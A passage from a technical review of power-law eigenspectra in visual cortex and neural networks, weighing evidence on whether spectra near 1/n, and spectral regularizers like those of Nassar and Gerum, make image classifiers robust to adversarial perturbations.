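The experiment needed the repeats because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. An ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) mixes this noise with the variation that the pictures cause. Stringer and colleagues therefore introduced cross-validated PCA, or cvPCA. It takes the principal directions $v_n$ from the first showing, projects the responses to both showings onto each direction, and averages the product over the $S$ images:

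$$\hat\lambda_n = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (v_n\cdot r_s)(v_n\cdot r'_s).$$

Here $r_s$ and $r'_s$ are the responses to image $s$ at the first and second showing, with the means subtracted. The noise is independent between showings, so it averages out of the product and leaves the variance due to the images.

These variances followed a power law with an exponent of 1.04 from the 11th to the 500th component. Photographs also have a power-law spectrum, and a layer with random weights passes it on. Simple inheritance from the images doesn't explain the cortical spectrum, because the power law persisted when the mice saw whitened images, from which the experimenters had removed the power law.

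Stringer and colleagues also used simpler stimuli, for which a differentiable code needs a steeper spectrum. The table compares their results with the critical exponent $1 + 2/d$ and with $1 + 3/d$, the exponent that Bietti and Bach derived for an infinitely wide layer of random ReLUs.

| Stimuli | Dimension $d$ | Critical exponent | Measured exponent | Random ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 1 | 3 | 3.51 | 4 |
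| Simplified images | 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Simplified images | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Photographs | large | just above 1 | 1.04 | just above 1 |

All the measured exponents are above the critical value, provided that photographs vary in more than 50 independent ways, which they almost certainly do. The result is good evidence that the theorem's limit applies to real neurons, because the exponent could have stayed near 1 for gratings and did not. It is weaker evidence that the cortex has tuned its code to the limit of smoothness. For all three simple stimulus sets, the exponent predicted by the random ReLU formula is slightly closer to the measured value than the critical exponent is. This match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes evenly spread inputs and the simplified images are not evenly spread. Still, an untrained layer would also show steeper spectra for simpler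 stimuli.

### A bend in the spectrum

cvPCA removes the noise from the variances but not from the directions. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that this biases the result. Noise tilts the estimated directions away from the true ones. By definition, no direction has more image-driven variance than the true first component, so a tilt can only lower the first estimate, and the lost variance turns up under later components. The estimated spectrum is then too flat. Pospisil and Pillow simulated recordings with the same noise as the real ones and a known exponent, and cvPCA consistently returned an exponent that was too low.

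Their alternative works with the moments of the spectrum, the averages of its powers:

$$m_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n^{\,p}.$$

An experimenter can estimate the spectrum's moments without bias, even from noisy recordings with fewer images than neurons. The method then looks for the spectrum whose moments best fit these estimates. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, 500 images and two repeats, it recovered the true power law at both low and high noise, while cvPCA failed at high noise.

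With this method, no single power law fitted the seven original recordings. A broken power law fitted much better, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The first ten components held about 30% of the variance. The cvPCA exponent for the same recordings averaged 1.01.

Whether this makes the code higher- or lower-dimensional than a $1/n$ spectrum depends on the measure. The effective dimension is 1.68 times higher, because it depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, and the first ten are closer to equal. But 357 components capture 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a $1/n$ spectrum. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law and describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional.

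The new method requires researchers to assume a shape for the spectrum before fitting it, and small eigenvalues contribute little to the higher moments. The tail exponent therefore probably depends more on the assumed shape than the exponent of the first ten components does.

If the reanalysis is right, no part of the mouse spectrum has the exponent of 1 that suggested the cortical code was at the limit of smoothness. A tail exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a differentiable code if photographs vary in more than ten independent ways. So the code may well be smooth, but the evidence that it exactly balances smoothness against efficiency is much weaker. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise alone could explain the spectrum's shape, an explanation that needs no constraint on smoothness. The most efficient linear code spreads its variance evenly when the input is clean, but when the input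 is noisy, it averages over inputs and its spectrum falls off steeply.

### Other estimates and other species

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex*, used a different estimator on the mouse recordings and obtained an exponent of 1.19, close to Pospisil and Pillow's 1.2 for the tail. They found the directions shared by the responses to two showings of the same images, then measured the variance along those directions with held-out images.

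Gauthaman and colleagues obtained an exponent of 1.85 for people, using data from eight volunteers who looked at about 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. The exponents varied little within each species (the standard deviation was 0.11 in both), so the researchers took the gap between the species as evidence against a universal, optimal exponent.

Some of the gap may come from the instruments. Functional MRI (fMRI), which was used with people, measures the blood supply of small cubes of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. Gauthaman and colleagues found that later components have finer patterns across the cortex, so averaging over a cube should weaken those components most and steepen the spectrum. When they plotted variance against pattern size instead of component rank, the exponents for the two species were close, at 5.27 for mice and 5.36 for people.

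The choice of estimator also affects the measured spectrum. In a companion paper, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) measured an exponent of about 1.6 across all the visually responsive parts of one person's cortex. They show that PCA, cvPCA and their own method give different spectra for the same person, and warn against comparing their human exponents directly with Stringer's 1.04.

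The evidence from monkeys is limited. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) applied cvPCA to recordings from macaque V1 and found an exponent close to 1. The data set has only 166 neurons, and they ask for larger recordings to confirm the result.

### Is the visual cortex robust?

The cortical spectrum matters for adversarial examples only if the cortex resists them. Researchers who study networks often assume it does. Nassar and colleagues describe biological systems as "naturally robust". People do recognize the altered photographs that fool a network, but the alterations were designed to fool the network, not people. A fair test needs perturbations designed against the neurons themselves, but nobody can compute a brain's gradients to design them.

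Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, got around this with a substitute network. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects, which they compare to the layer just before a network's class scores. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites' responses, used PGD on this model to design a perturbation for each site and image, and showed the monkey the perturbed images. After each session they retrained the model on the new responses and designed better perturbations. With an $\ell_2$ perturbation budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day.

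They defined the sensitivity of a site as the largest change in its response $r_i$ within the budget, averaged over images and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its responses to unaltered images:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big].$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire in spikes per second, with network units, whose scale is arbitrary.

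The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The test favoured the neurons, because the attacks on them were designed on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used PGD with the true gradients and 100 random starts. The neurons' measured sensitivity is therefore a lower bound.

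A perturbation of length 4.0 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. For comparison, changing a single pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1.73. With a budget of 10, perturbed pictures from the least preferred category drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, against 216 for pictures from the preferred category. At a budget of 1, the neurons already responded measurably, but people asked to detect the perturbation were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

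Guo and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with the apparent robustness of perception. Primates might misperceive objects if the attacks were good enough, or the brain might correct the errors, either in the IT population as a whole or in a later area. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that adversarial changes made for networks have some influence on people's judgements, which gives the first possibility some support.

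Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made the second possibility harder to defend in its simplest form, in which the shifts of individual neurons cancel out across a population. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, they set out to push the activity of a group of typically ten IT sites in a chosen direction while leaving the other directions alone. In tests on three monkeys, subtle perturbations moved the group by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, with side effects less than half as large. In one set of examples, the perturbations raised single sites by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, about as much as their whole normal range or more. A later area that reads such a group would receive a clearly altered signal. However, ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, and the experiments measured neural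 activity, not what the monkeys perceived. A correction that draws on many more neurons remains possible.

These results complicate the use of the cortex as a model for networks. Single units in the cortex are more stable than those in an ordinary network, which fits the smoothness argument, but adversarial training already makes networks as stable without copying the brain. The spectra were measured in V1, mostly in mice, while the attacks were on IT in macaques, so the two sets of results can't show that neurons with a steeper spectrum are more robust.

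A model can also match the cortex well on ordinary pictures and still react very differently to a perturbation. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted 14 pretrained networks to fMRI responses from areas of the human cortex that prefer faces, bodies or scenes. All the models predicted the responses to new images about equally well, but tiny perturbations changed the predictions of the ordinary models drastically and those of the adversarially trained models much less. Prediction accuracy, like a measured spectrum, does not show how a model reacts to such small changes. Their conclusion that the robust models are closer to the brain assumes that the real areas would barely respond to the perturbations, which they did not test. The results from monkeys partly support this assumption, since IT was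 far more stable than an ordinary network, though not immune.

cvPCA is designed to discard noise, so it could not reveal whether neural noise helps protect the cortex. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) examined networks whose responses vary randomly, similarly to those of neurons. The noise reduced adversarial vulnerability in both visual and auditory networks but also reduced clean accuracy somewhat. It made the representations of clean and perturbed stimuli overlap, which is a different geometry from that of adversarially trained networks. Because the networks are random, some of the apparent gain in robustness could be due to gradient masking.

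### The exponent and noise in small networks

Jiang and colleagues looked for a link between the exponent and robustness in networks small enough to study layer by layer. Each of the eight hidden layers has its own fixed, random readout that assigns a digit to the image. A layer learns only from the errors of its own readout, so they could measure accuracy at every layer. The exponent rose steadily with depth, but accuracy on clean digits peaked at the second layer and then fell very slightly.

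They then added Gaussian noise to the input of each layer, raising its standard deviation from 0.1 to 4.0 in 40 steps, and recomputed the accuracy and the exponent at each step. In the first three layers, both fell, and the relation between them was almost perfectly linear, with $R^2$ above 0.99. In deeper layers, whose exponents were above about 1, the exponent hardly changed and the linear relation no longer held.

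Each straight line may show only that more noise lowers both the exponent and the accuracy, not that a layer with a higher exponent tolerates noise better. Jiang and colleagues computed the exponent from the noisy representations, and noise by itself flattens a spectrum. Suppose the first ten variances fall as $1/n^2$, from 1 to 0.01, and noise adds 0.1 to each. They now run from 1.1 to 0.11, and the slope between the first and the tenth falls from 2 to 1. Noise also makes digits harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues derive the relation by treating both quantities as functions of the noise strength.

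The comparison between layers would be more relevant, because the deeper layers had higher exponents and kept more of their accuracy. But the experiment did not control for the scale of the activities. Jiang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the pixel values entering the first layer and to the activities entering each later layer, without rescaling those activities. If the activities in one layer are five times as large as in another, the same noise is five times weaker relative to them. The deeper layers could have tolerated noise better because of larger activities, a steeper spectrum or both.

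Perturbing each layer's own input also leaves out any amplification by earlier layers. An attacker can alter only the image, but each layer may amplify the alteration before passing it on. The experiment shows how well one layer tolerates a disturbance of its input, but a network could pass this test at every layer and still be fragile if each layer made the disturbance somewhat larger.

The results for FGSM were more complicated. Jiang and colleagues again perturbed each layer's input, this time along the sign of the gradient of that layer's own loss. The first few layers failed badly, while the last ones kept some of their accuracy. As the attack grew stronger, the exponent rose to a peak and then fell, so over part of the range it increased while accuracy dropped. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial inputs add detail along the directions that lead to the decision boundary.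 The exponent tracked damage from random noise better than damage from adversarial perturbations, which are the subject of this report.

### Exponents after adversarial training

Kong and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing whole networks on clean images. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two common image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 3 in the $\ell_2$ norm for ResNet-50 and up to 0.5/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for ResNet-18. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ResNet-18 perturbations have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 0.76, so its training was much milder. They ran 2,816 photographs through each network and fitted the exponent at each layer.

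The robust version had the higher exponent across the layers of both networks, and this held at other image resolutions. But the difference was small, and even the robust networks had exponents far below 1. Kong and colleagues read this as agreeing with the theorem, since attacks can still fool the robust networks. A more natural conclusion is that a network doesn't need an exponent of 1 to be fairly robust. One of the networks that Guo's group found slightly less sensitive than monkey neurons was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on the same photographs with the same budget. Such a network can apparently match the stability of single IT neurons with exponents far below the cortical value.

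Kong and colleagues also investigated why the spectra differ. In mouse V1, the later principal components carry finer visual detail, so a flat spectrum could mean that much of the variance in a network's responses comes from fine patterns. They showed the networks striped patches at ten spatial frequencies, from broad to very narrow stripes, and recorded which frequency each artificial neuron preferred. Many preferred the narrowest stripes, unlike neurons in macaque V1. The robust networks had fewer artificial neurons with this preference.

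A score for how closely a network's preferences match those of macaque V1 rose from 0.763 to 0.817 in the robust ResNet-50, and from 0.771 to 0.790 in the robust ResNet-18. The standard deviations across 1,000 simulated experiments were between 0.032 and 0.039, so the first increase is modest and the second is only about half a standard deviation. ResNet-18 may have changed less because its training was milder. The robust networks also predicted the responses of real V1 neurons better.

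These results suggest that the higher exponent and the robustness have a common cause. Fine, faint patterns are easy for an attacker to add within a small budget. A network that learns to ignore them would become harder to fool, and the variance of its later components would also shrink. The higher exponent would then be a by-product of ignoring these patterns, and steepening the spectrum in some other way might not improve robustness. Adversarial training also changes the margins and the steepness of the whole map, and either change could produce the robustness independently of the spectrum. A comparison of only two pairs of networks can't separate these explanations. Kong and colleagues propose penalizing slowly decaying spectra during training, which would test the exponent's own effect more directly.

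### Different parts of the spectrum

These exponents can't all be compared on one scale with 1 as the border between rough and smooth. They come from different parts of the spectrum, and in both the cortex and the networks, the slope of the spectrum changes from one part to another.

| System | Method | Components | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, photographs | cvPCA | 11–500 | 1.04 |
| Mouse V1, same recordings | Moments | First ten; all later ones | 0.5; 1.2 |
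| Locally trained digit networks | PCA | 1–10 | Below 1 in the first layer, then rising |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | PCA | 10–999 | Well below 1, higher after adversarial training |

In mouse cortex, the fitted exponent depends strongly on the range of components used. If the spectrum has the shape Pospisil and Pillow found, fitting over Jiang and colleagues' range gives an exponent of about 0.5, while Kong and colleagues' range gives about 1.2. The same neurons would therefore count as rough in one study and smooth in the other. The spectrum of the digit networks also steepens after about the tenth component, but it does so with a sudden drop, so a fit starting there would measure something different. A layer of 200 units also has no components beyond the 200th.

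In a fit from component 10 to 999, half of the points lie beyond component 500, where Stringer's range ends. Many spectra curve gently, and for these the two fits can give different exponents even though their ranges overlap. The methods also differ. PCA is adequate for an ordinary network, which gives the same response to the same image every time, but the cortical exponents depend on how well an estimator removes the noise.

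Comparisons within one study are much safer. Kong and colleagues repeated their fits on components 1 to 1,000, and the robust networks still had the higher exponents. Their finding that both kinds of network have lower exponents than the cortex also looks fairly secure, because their fitting range is close to Stringer's and correcting the bias of cvPCA would raise the cortical exponent, widening the gap. But there is no basis for comparing the 1.0 at which Jiang's curves change direction with the 1.04 of the mouse cortex. The two numbers describe different components of differently shaped spectra, and their similarity is probably a coincidence.

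### Measuring displacement instead

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far an attack moves an image's representation, which a spectrum does not show. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits. Three were trained on clean images and 45 adversarially, using three kinds of one-step attack at five budgets, with three random starts for each combination. They compared the last hidden layer's representations of 1,000 test images before and after an attack.

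Their main measure is the average distance that a representation moves, divided by a typical distance between two clean images in the same network. This corrects for the scale of the activities, which Jiang's group did not do in its experiments. They computed the distances in a three-dimensional map of the representations, which may distort the distances, and reported results for the raw activities separately. They also counted how often an image's clean version was among the ten clean images nearest to its perturbed version.

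The networks ranked differently on accuracy and on how far their representations moved. The networks trained with an attack labelled $\ell_\infty$ lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained on. But at the three largest budgets, their representations moved the furthest when averaged over all three attacks. At the largest budget, only 30% of their perturbed images still had the clean version among their nearest neighbours. The representations of the networks trained with FGSM moved the least. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry capture different aspects of robustness.

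Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. The attack labelled $\ell_\infty$ multiplies the gradient by a constant, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves that far, and most others move much less. At one budget, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under this attack. The networks trained on this attack looked robust because their test was easier, as Ismalej and colleagues themselves point out.

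Under the same attack, accuracy and geometry agree. The table shows the results for FGSM at the largest budget.

| Training | Loss of accuracy (points) | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Attack labelled $\ell_\infty$ | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Smaller displacements went with smaller losses of accuracy, as the smoothness argument predicts, but the two did not shrink in proportion. Training on the weaker attack cut the displacement by 28% and the loss of accuracy by only 16%, while training on FGSM cut them by 50% and 62%. The mismatch may arise because displacement does not account for the margin.

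The agreement also depends on single-step attacks, and a network that resists those is not necessarily robust. Ismalej and colleagues saw a known instability of single-step training in the clean accuracy of the FGSM-trained networks. Both the displacement and the loss of accuracy might be quite different under PGD.

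## Experiments that force a network's spectrum to a chosen shape

Adding a penalty on the spectrum during training tests the causal claim better than comparing finished networks does, because the architecture, images and optimizer stay the same, so any difference in robustness comes from the penalty.

A gain in robustness may not come from the spectrum itself, because the penalty used to shape the spectrum can have side effects, such as changing how well the network fits its training images. Isolating the effect of the shape requires applying the same penalty at the same strength with different targets. Nassar and colleagues used a single target, the $1/n$ spectrum of mouse cortex, and found that it often made networks more robust. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, varied the target and usually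 got the most robustness from spectra much steeper than $1/n$.

### A penalty with a 1/n target

The spectral regularizer of Nassar's group compares each eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ of a layer of $N$ units with a target $\gamma_n$:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=\tau}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\left(0,\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right], \qquad \gamma_n = \lambda_\tau\,\frac{\tau}{n}.$$

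$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the experiments used values of 1, 2 and 5. The cut-off $\tau$ is 10 because the power law in mouse cortex starts at about the tenth component. The first nine eigenvalues are therefore free, and the tenth fixes the height of the target curve.

The squared term penalizes an excess and a shortfall of variance equally, while the other term penalizes only an excess. An eigenvalue 50% above its target adds 0.75 to the penalty, and one 50% below adds 0.25. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this asymmetry meant that decay faster than $1/n$ might be beneficial. Nassar and colleagues replied that they wanted to come as close to $1/n$ as possible without letting the exponent fall below 1, where the theorem rules out continuity.

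But an exponent of 1 is below the critical value $1 + 2/d$ for every finite $d$. Nassar's group assumed that $d$, the number of independent ways in which handwritten digits vary, is large enough to ignore the $2/d$ term. If $d$ were 10, the critical exponent would be 1.2, and the theorem that motivated the target would imply that an infinitely wide layer meeting it is non-differentiable.

Computing the eigenvalues of a layer takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, and the penalty needs them at every training step. Nassar and colleagues therefore computed the eigenvectors $V$ only once per epoch (one pass through the training set), using all the training images. For each batch of images they then took

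$$\hat\lambda_i = \big(V^\top \Sigma_{\text{batch}} V\big)_{ii}$$

as the eigenvalues and treated $V$ as a constant when computing gradients. These numbers are exact only as long as the stored directions are still the principal components. When the weights change, each $\hat\lambda_i$ becomes a weighted average of the batch's true eigenvalues, with weights equal to the squared cosines between the stored direction and the current ones. Averaging evens them out, so out-of-date directions make the spectrum look flatter than it is.

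To limit this error, Nassar and colleagues used a low learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which keeps the weights from moving far within an epoch. They also needed batches at least as large as the widest layer to estimate the eigenvalues reasonably well, so they used batches 1.5 times the width of that layer. The conference's summary review described the paper as borderline, recommended acceptance, and included a request for evidence on how the batch size and the frozen eigenvectors affected the results.

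### What the penalty did on handwritten digits

All the experiments used MNIST. Nassar's group tested three architectures. The first had a single hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoidal units. The second was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The third was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 1,000 ordinary units.

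They attacked each network with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD at a step size of 0.01, over a range of $\ell_\infty$ budgets. No network was trained on adversarial examples. The results are averages over three random starts, and those for the spectral penalty are for the best of its three strengths.

| Network | Intervention | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Penalty on that layer | Higher |
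| Perceptron | Second layer whitened | Lower |
| Perceptron | Second layer whitened, penalty on last layer | Lower |
| Perceptron | Penalty on last layer | Unchanged |
| Perceptron | Penalty on all layers | Higher |
| Convolutional | Penalty on last layer | Higher |
| Convolutional | Penalty on all layers | Higher, about as with the last layer alone |
| Both deep networks | Jacobian penalty | Higher than with any spectral penalty |

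In the network with one hidden layer, the penalty brought the spectrum close to $1/n$, and the network resisted both attacks much better than the ordinary one. The layer also used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and variance. Batch normalization helped the spectrum reach $1/n$ sooner, but it didn't make the ordinary network any more robust.

The penalized layer needed many more components to reach 90% of its variance, so robustness rose with the dimensionality of the representation. This fits the cautious claim that a spectrum near $1/n$ strikes a good balance. It goes against the simpler claim that faster decay makes a network more robust, because here the ordinary network had the lower-dimensional representation and was less robust.

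#### The whitened middle layer

Nassar and colleagues next asked whether a good last layer could make up for a bad layer before it. They whitened the second hidden layer of the perceptron, replacing its activities $h$ with

$$\tilde h = R^{-1}(h-\mu), \qquad RR^\top = \Sigma,$$

which makes all the variances equal. The network became less robust. They then added the spectral penalty to the last hidden layer, and its spectrum acquired a $1/n$ tail, but the network stayed as fragile as before.

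A last layer with the desired spectrum is therefore not enough to make a network robust. The result is weaker evidence on whether the flat spectrum in the middle caused the damage, because whitening also changes the slopes. It stretches the $n$th principal component by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_n}$. If the variances had fallen as $1/n^2$, whitening would stretch the 100th component a hundred times as much as the first, along with any perturbation in that direction. Such a stretch helps an attacker most in the directions where natural images hardly vary.

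The next layer could in principle undo the whitening. Once $R$ and $\mu$ are fixed, multiplying that layer's weights by $R$ and adjusting its constants gives exactly the same network as without whitening. Whitening therefore doesn't force a network to be fragile, but it makes faint components as prominent as strong ones at the start of each training step, and the network then seems to learn to rely on them more.

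#### One layer or all of them

Regularizing only the last layer of the perceptron, without whitening, did not improve its robustness, but it did change which image features the spectrum depended on. Nassar's group computed the derivative of each eigenvalue with respect to the pixels, and these sensitivity maps became more structured. More structured maps evidently don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

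Regularizing all three hidden layers made the perceptron more robust. This probably wasn't just because the total penalty was stronger, since regularizing the last layer alone didn't help at any of the three strengths tried. But only the last layer's spectrum reached $1/n$, while those of the earlier layers just moved closer to it. Nassar and colleagues suggest trying target exponents that start above 1 in the early layers and fall to 1 with depth.

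Penalizing only the last hidden layer helped the convolutional network, and regularizing its other layers added little. Nobody has explained why this result differs from the perceptron's. Shared filters may already restrict what the early layers can do, leaving less for a penalty to correct.

#### A better defence without the 1/n spectrum

For comparison, Nassar's group penalized the slope of the loss itself:

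$$\frac{\beta_J}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\right\|^2, \qquad \beta_J = 0.01,$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. They call this Jacobian regularization. It directly discourages the steepness that an attacker exploits, and it protected both deep networks better than the spectral penalty did. The resulting spectra did not follow $1/n$. According to one of the reviews of Nassar and colleagues, they fell considerably faster.

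Under white noise, the gap between the two penalties shrank for the perceptron, and the ranking reversed for the convolutional network, with spectral regularization outperforming the Jacobian penalty. Resistance to noise poorly predicts resistance to attacks, but the reversal suggests that the two penalties change different properties of the network.

Another reviewer concluded that a $1/n$ spectrum is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Nassar's group agree in their paper that it isn't necessary, but they still write that networks with such a spectrum are robust. Their own perceptron is a counterexample if only the last layer has to follow $1/n$. The claim could still hold for networks in which every layer does, but the penalty didn't produce a deep network of that kind.

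### A penalty with an adjustable exponent

Gerum's group measured the exponent directly and penalized its distance from a target $\alpha^*$. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

$$\alpha = -\frac{\sum_n(\log n-\overline{\log n})(\log\lambda_n-\overline{\log\lambda})}{\sum_n(\log n-\overline{\log n})^2}, \qquad R=\beta\,|\alpha-\alpha^*|.$$

The sums run over the range in which the plotted spectrum looks straight, and bars denote averages over that range. These experiments used a weak penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ and a strong one with $\beta = 1$. These strengths aren't comparable with those of Nassar's group, because the two formulas measure different quantities.

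Gerum and colleagues largely reused the earlier architectures, with tanh units. They also trained the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which Nassar's group had left for future work. They again used FGSM and 40 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.01, and chose the budget for each network so that the attack roughly halved its accuracy.

| Network and images | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent under attack |
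|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 3 | Higher exponents did better |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | About 2.4 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower values | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Below 1 | About 3 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was highest with a weak penalty and exponents below 1, while robustness had a broad peak at exponents around 3 with a strong penalty. For the convolutional network on digits, the paper's introduction says that exponents around 1 were best for robustness too, but its results show no pronounced maximum.

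These attacks are mild. A budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual limit. On MNIST, a budget of 0.05 halved the accuracy of Gerum's perceptrons, but Shah and Raj (2023) used six times that, 0.3, for adversarial training in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*. The sweep shows only which of these fragile networks are somewhat more robust, and the ranking might change at the usual budgets.

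The best evidence that the exponent itself affects robustness comes from the network with one hidden layer. When the weak penalty gave this network the same exponent as an unregularized one, the two were equally robust to both attacks. Robustness rose when Gerum and colleagues raised the target exponent but kept the same penalty at the same strength, so the presence of a penalty alone can't explain the gain.

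However, a distant target also keeps the penalty active for longer, because the layer takes longer to reach it. Training was also short. With 60,000 digits in batches of 2,500, 50 epochs come to only 1,200 steps at a low learning rate, and the network's clean accuracy was between 93% and 95%. An ordinary perceptron in Shah and Raj's experiments reached 98.4%. Some of the differences between targets could therefore reflect how far training had progressed, and they might shrink with longer runs.

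Gerum and colleagues suggest that their best exponents exceed the brain's because the brain handles many tasks and so may need a high-dimensional code, while a network that only sorts images into ten classes may do best with a few relevant features. They also mention a 2022 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which the unregularized networks with the best classification performance had exponents near 1. Networks that learn well might end up with exponents near 1 even if forcing the exponent to that value does not help.

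### Why the results conflict

Both groups trained a single hidden layer of 2,000 units on the same digits with the same learning rate. In the experiment by Nassar's group, the penalty raised the effective dimension and the network became more robust. In the sweep, robustness increased as the spectrum became steeper, which concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. Nassar's group only tried a target of 1, so their results don't show that 1 is better than 2 or 3. But they do show that making a spectrum flatter improved robustness, when the sweep suggests it should have reduced it.

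#### Strength of the penalty

The most likely explanation is that a strong penalty helps more or less regardless of its target. In the sweep, networks with one hidden layer were generally more robust under the strong penalty than under the weak one, and a higher exponent made them more robust still. Nassar and colleagues compared networks with and without a penalty, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its target. Their network may have gained only from the strength, and not from the target of 1.

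Some independent evidence suggests that such a penalty has effects beyond the exponent. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, applied Gerum's penalty to one layer of a ResNet-50 that learned from unlabelled photographs. They measured how well the layer's units predicted neurons in monkey IT, and how well the neurons predicted the units. How well the units predicted the neurons depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the exponent it produced. In the other direction, penalized networks with about the same exponent as the unregularized network scored lower than it did, so the penalty must have changed something that the exponent doesn't capture.

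#### Fitting range

The penalties also act on different parts of the spectrum. Nassar's penalty covers every component from the tenth onwards, so in a layer of 2,000 units it mostly constrains the far tail. Gerum's covers only a chosen straight stretch, which Kostousov and colleagues set to components 5 to 15. Suppose the variances of a layer fall as $n^{-3}$ up to the tenth component and as $n^{-1}$ after it. Nassar's penalty would then be zero, while a fit over components 5 to 15 would give an exponent of about 2.3.

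Such bends do occur in practice. Ren and colleagues found two power laws with different exponents in their networks' layers, and the first exponent increased with depth under ordinary training. But the fitting range can't explain the whole conflict. The layer in the example would have more than 90% of its variance in its first three components, whereas Nassar's regularized layer had a much higher dimension than the ordinary one.

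#### Scale and slope

Neither penalty controls the size of the activities, because rescaling a layer's activities changes neither the ratios in Nassar's formula nor the exponent in Gerum's. Networks can therefore match the target spectrum while differing greatly in the scale of their activities and in how steeply those activities change with the image.

Sigmoidal and tanh units respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones. A network might change its spectrum by pushing more units into the flat part of the curve, where they hardly respond to small changes. Its added robustness would then come from the lower slopes rather than the spectrum. Neither group reports its networks' slopes or margins, so it is unclear how often this happened.

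#### Which components the next layer uses

A spectrum can also have opposite effects depending on what the rest of the network does with it. Take a score $s = w\cdot h$ with weights $w_n$ along the principal components of the layer. A displacement of length $r$ in the layer can shift the score by up to $r\|w\|$, while natural images spread the score by $\sqrt{\sum_n w_n^2\lambda_n}$. The ratio

$$\frac{r\,\|w\|}{\sqrt{\sum_n w_n^2\lambda_n}}$$

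measures how large the shift is by the standards of ordinary images. If $\lambda_n = n^{-2}$ and the score uses only the first component, a displacement of 0.01 shifts it by a hundredth of its standard deviation. If the score uses only the 100th component, the same displacement shifts it by a full standard deviation.

A network can lower this ratio by relying less on low-variance components, which a steep target may encourage, or by increasing the variance of the components it uses, which a flatter target may do. This could explain robustness gains at exponents of both 1 and 3. Increasing the variance helps only if the variance from natural images grows more than the attacker's displacement, since simply stretching a component enlarges both equally.

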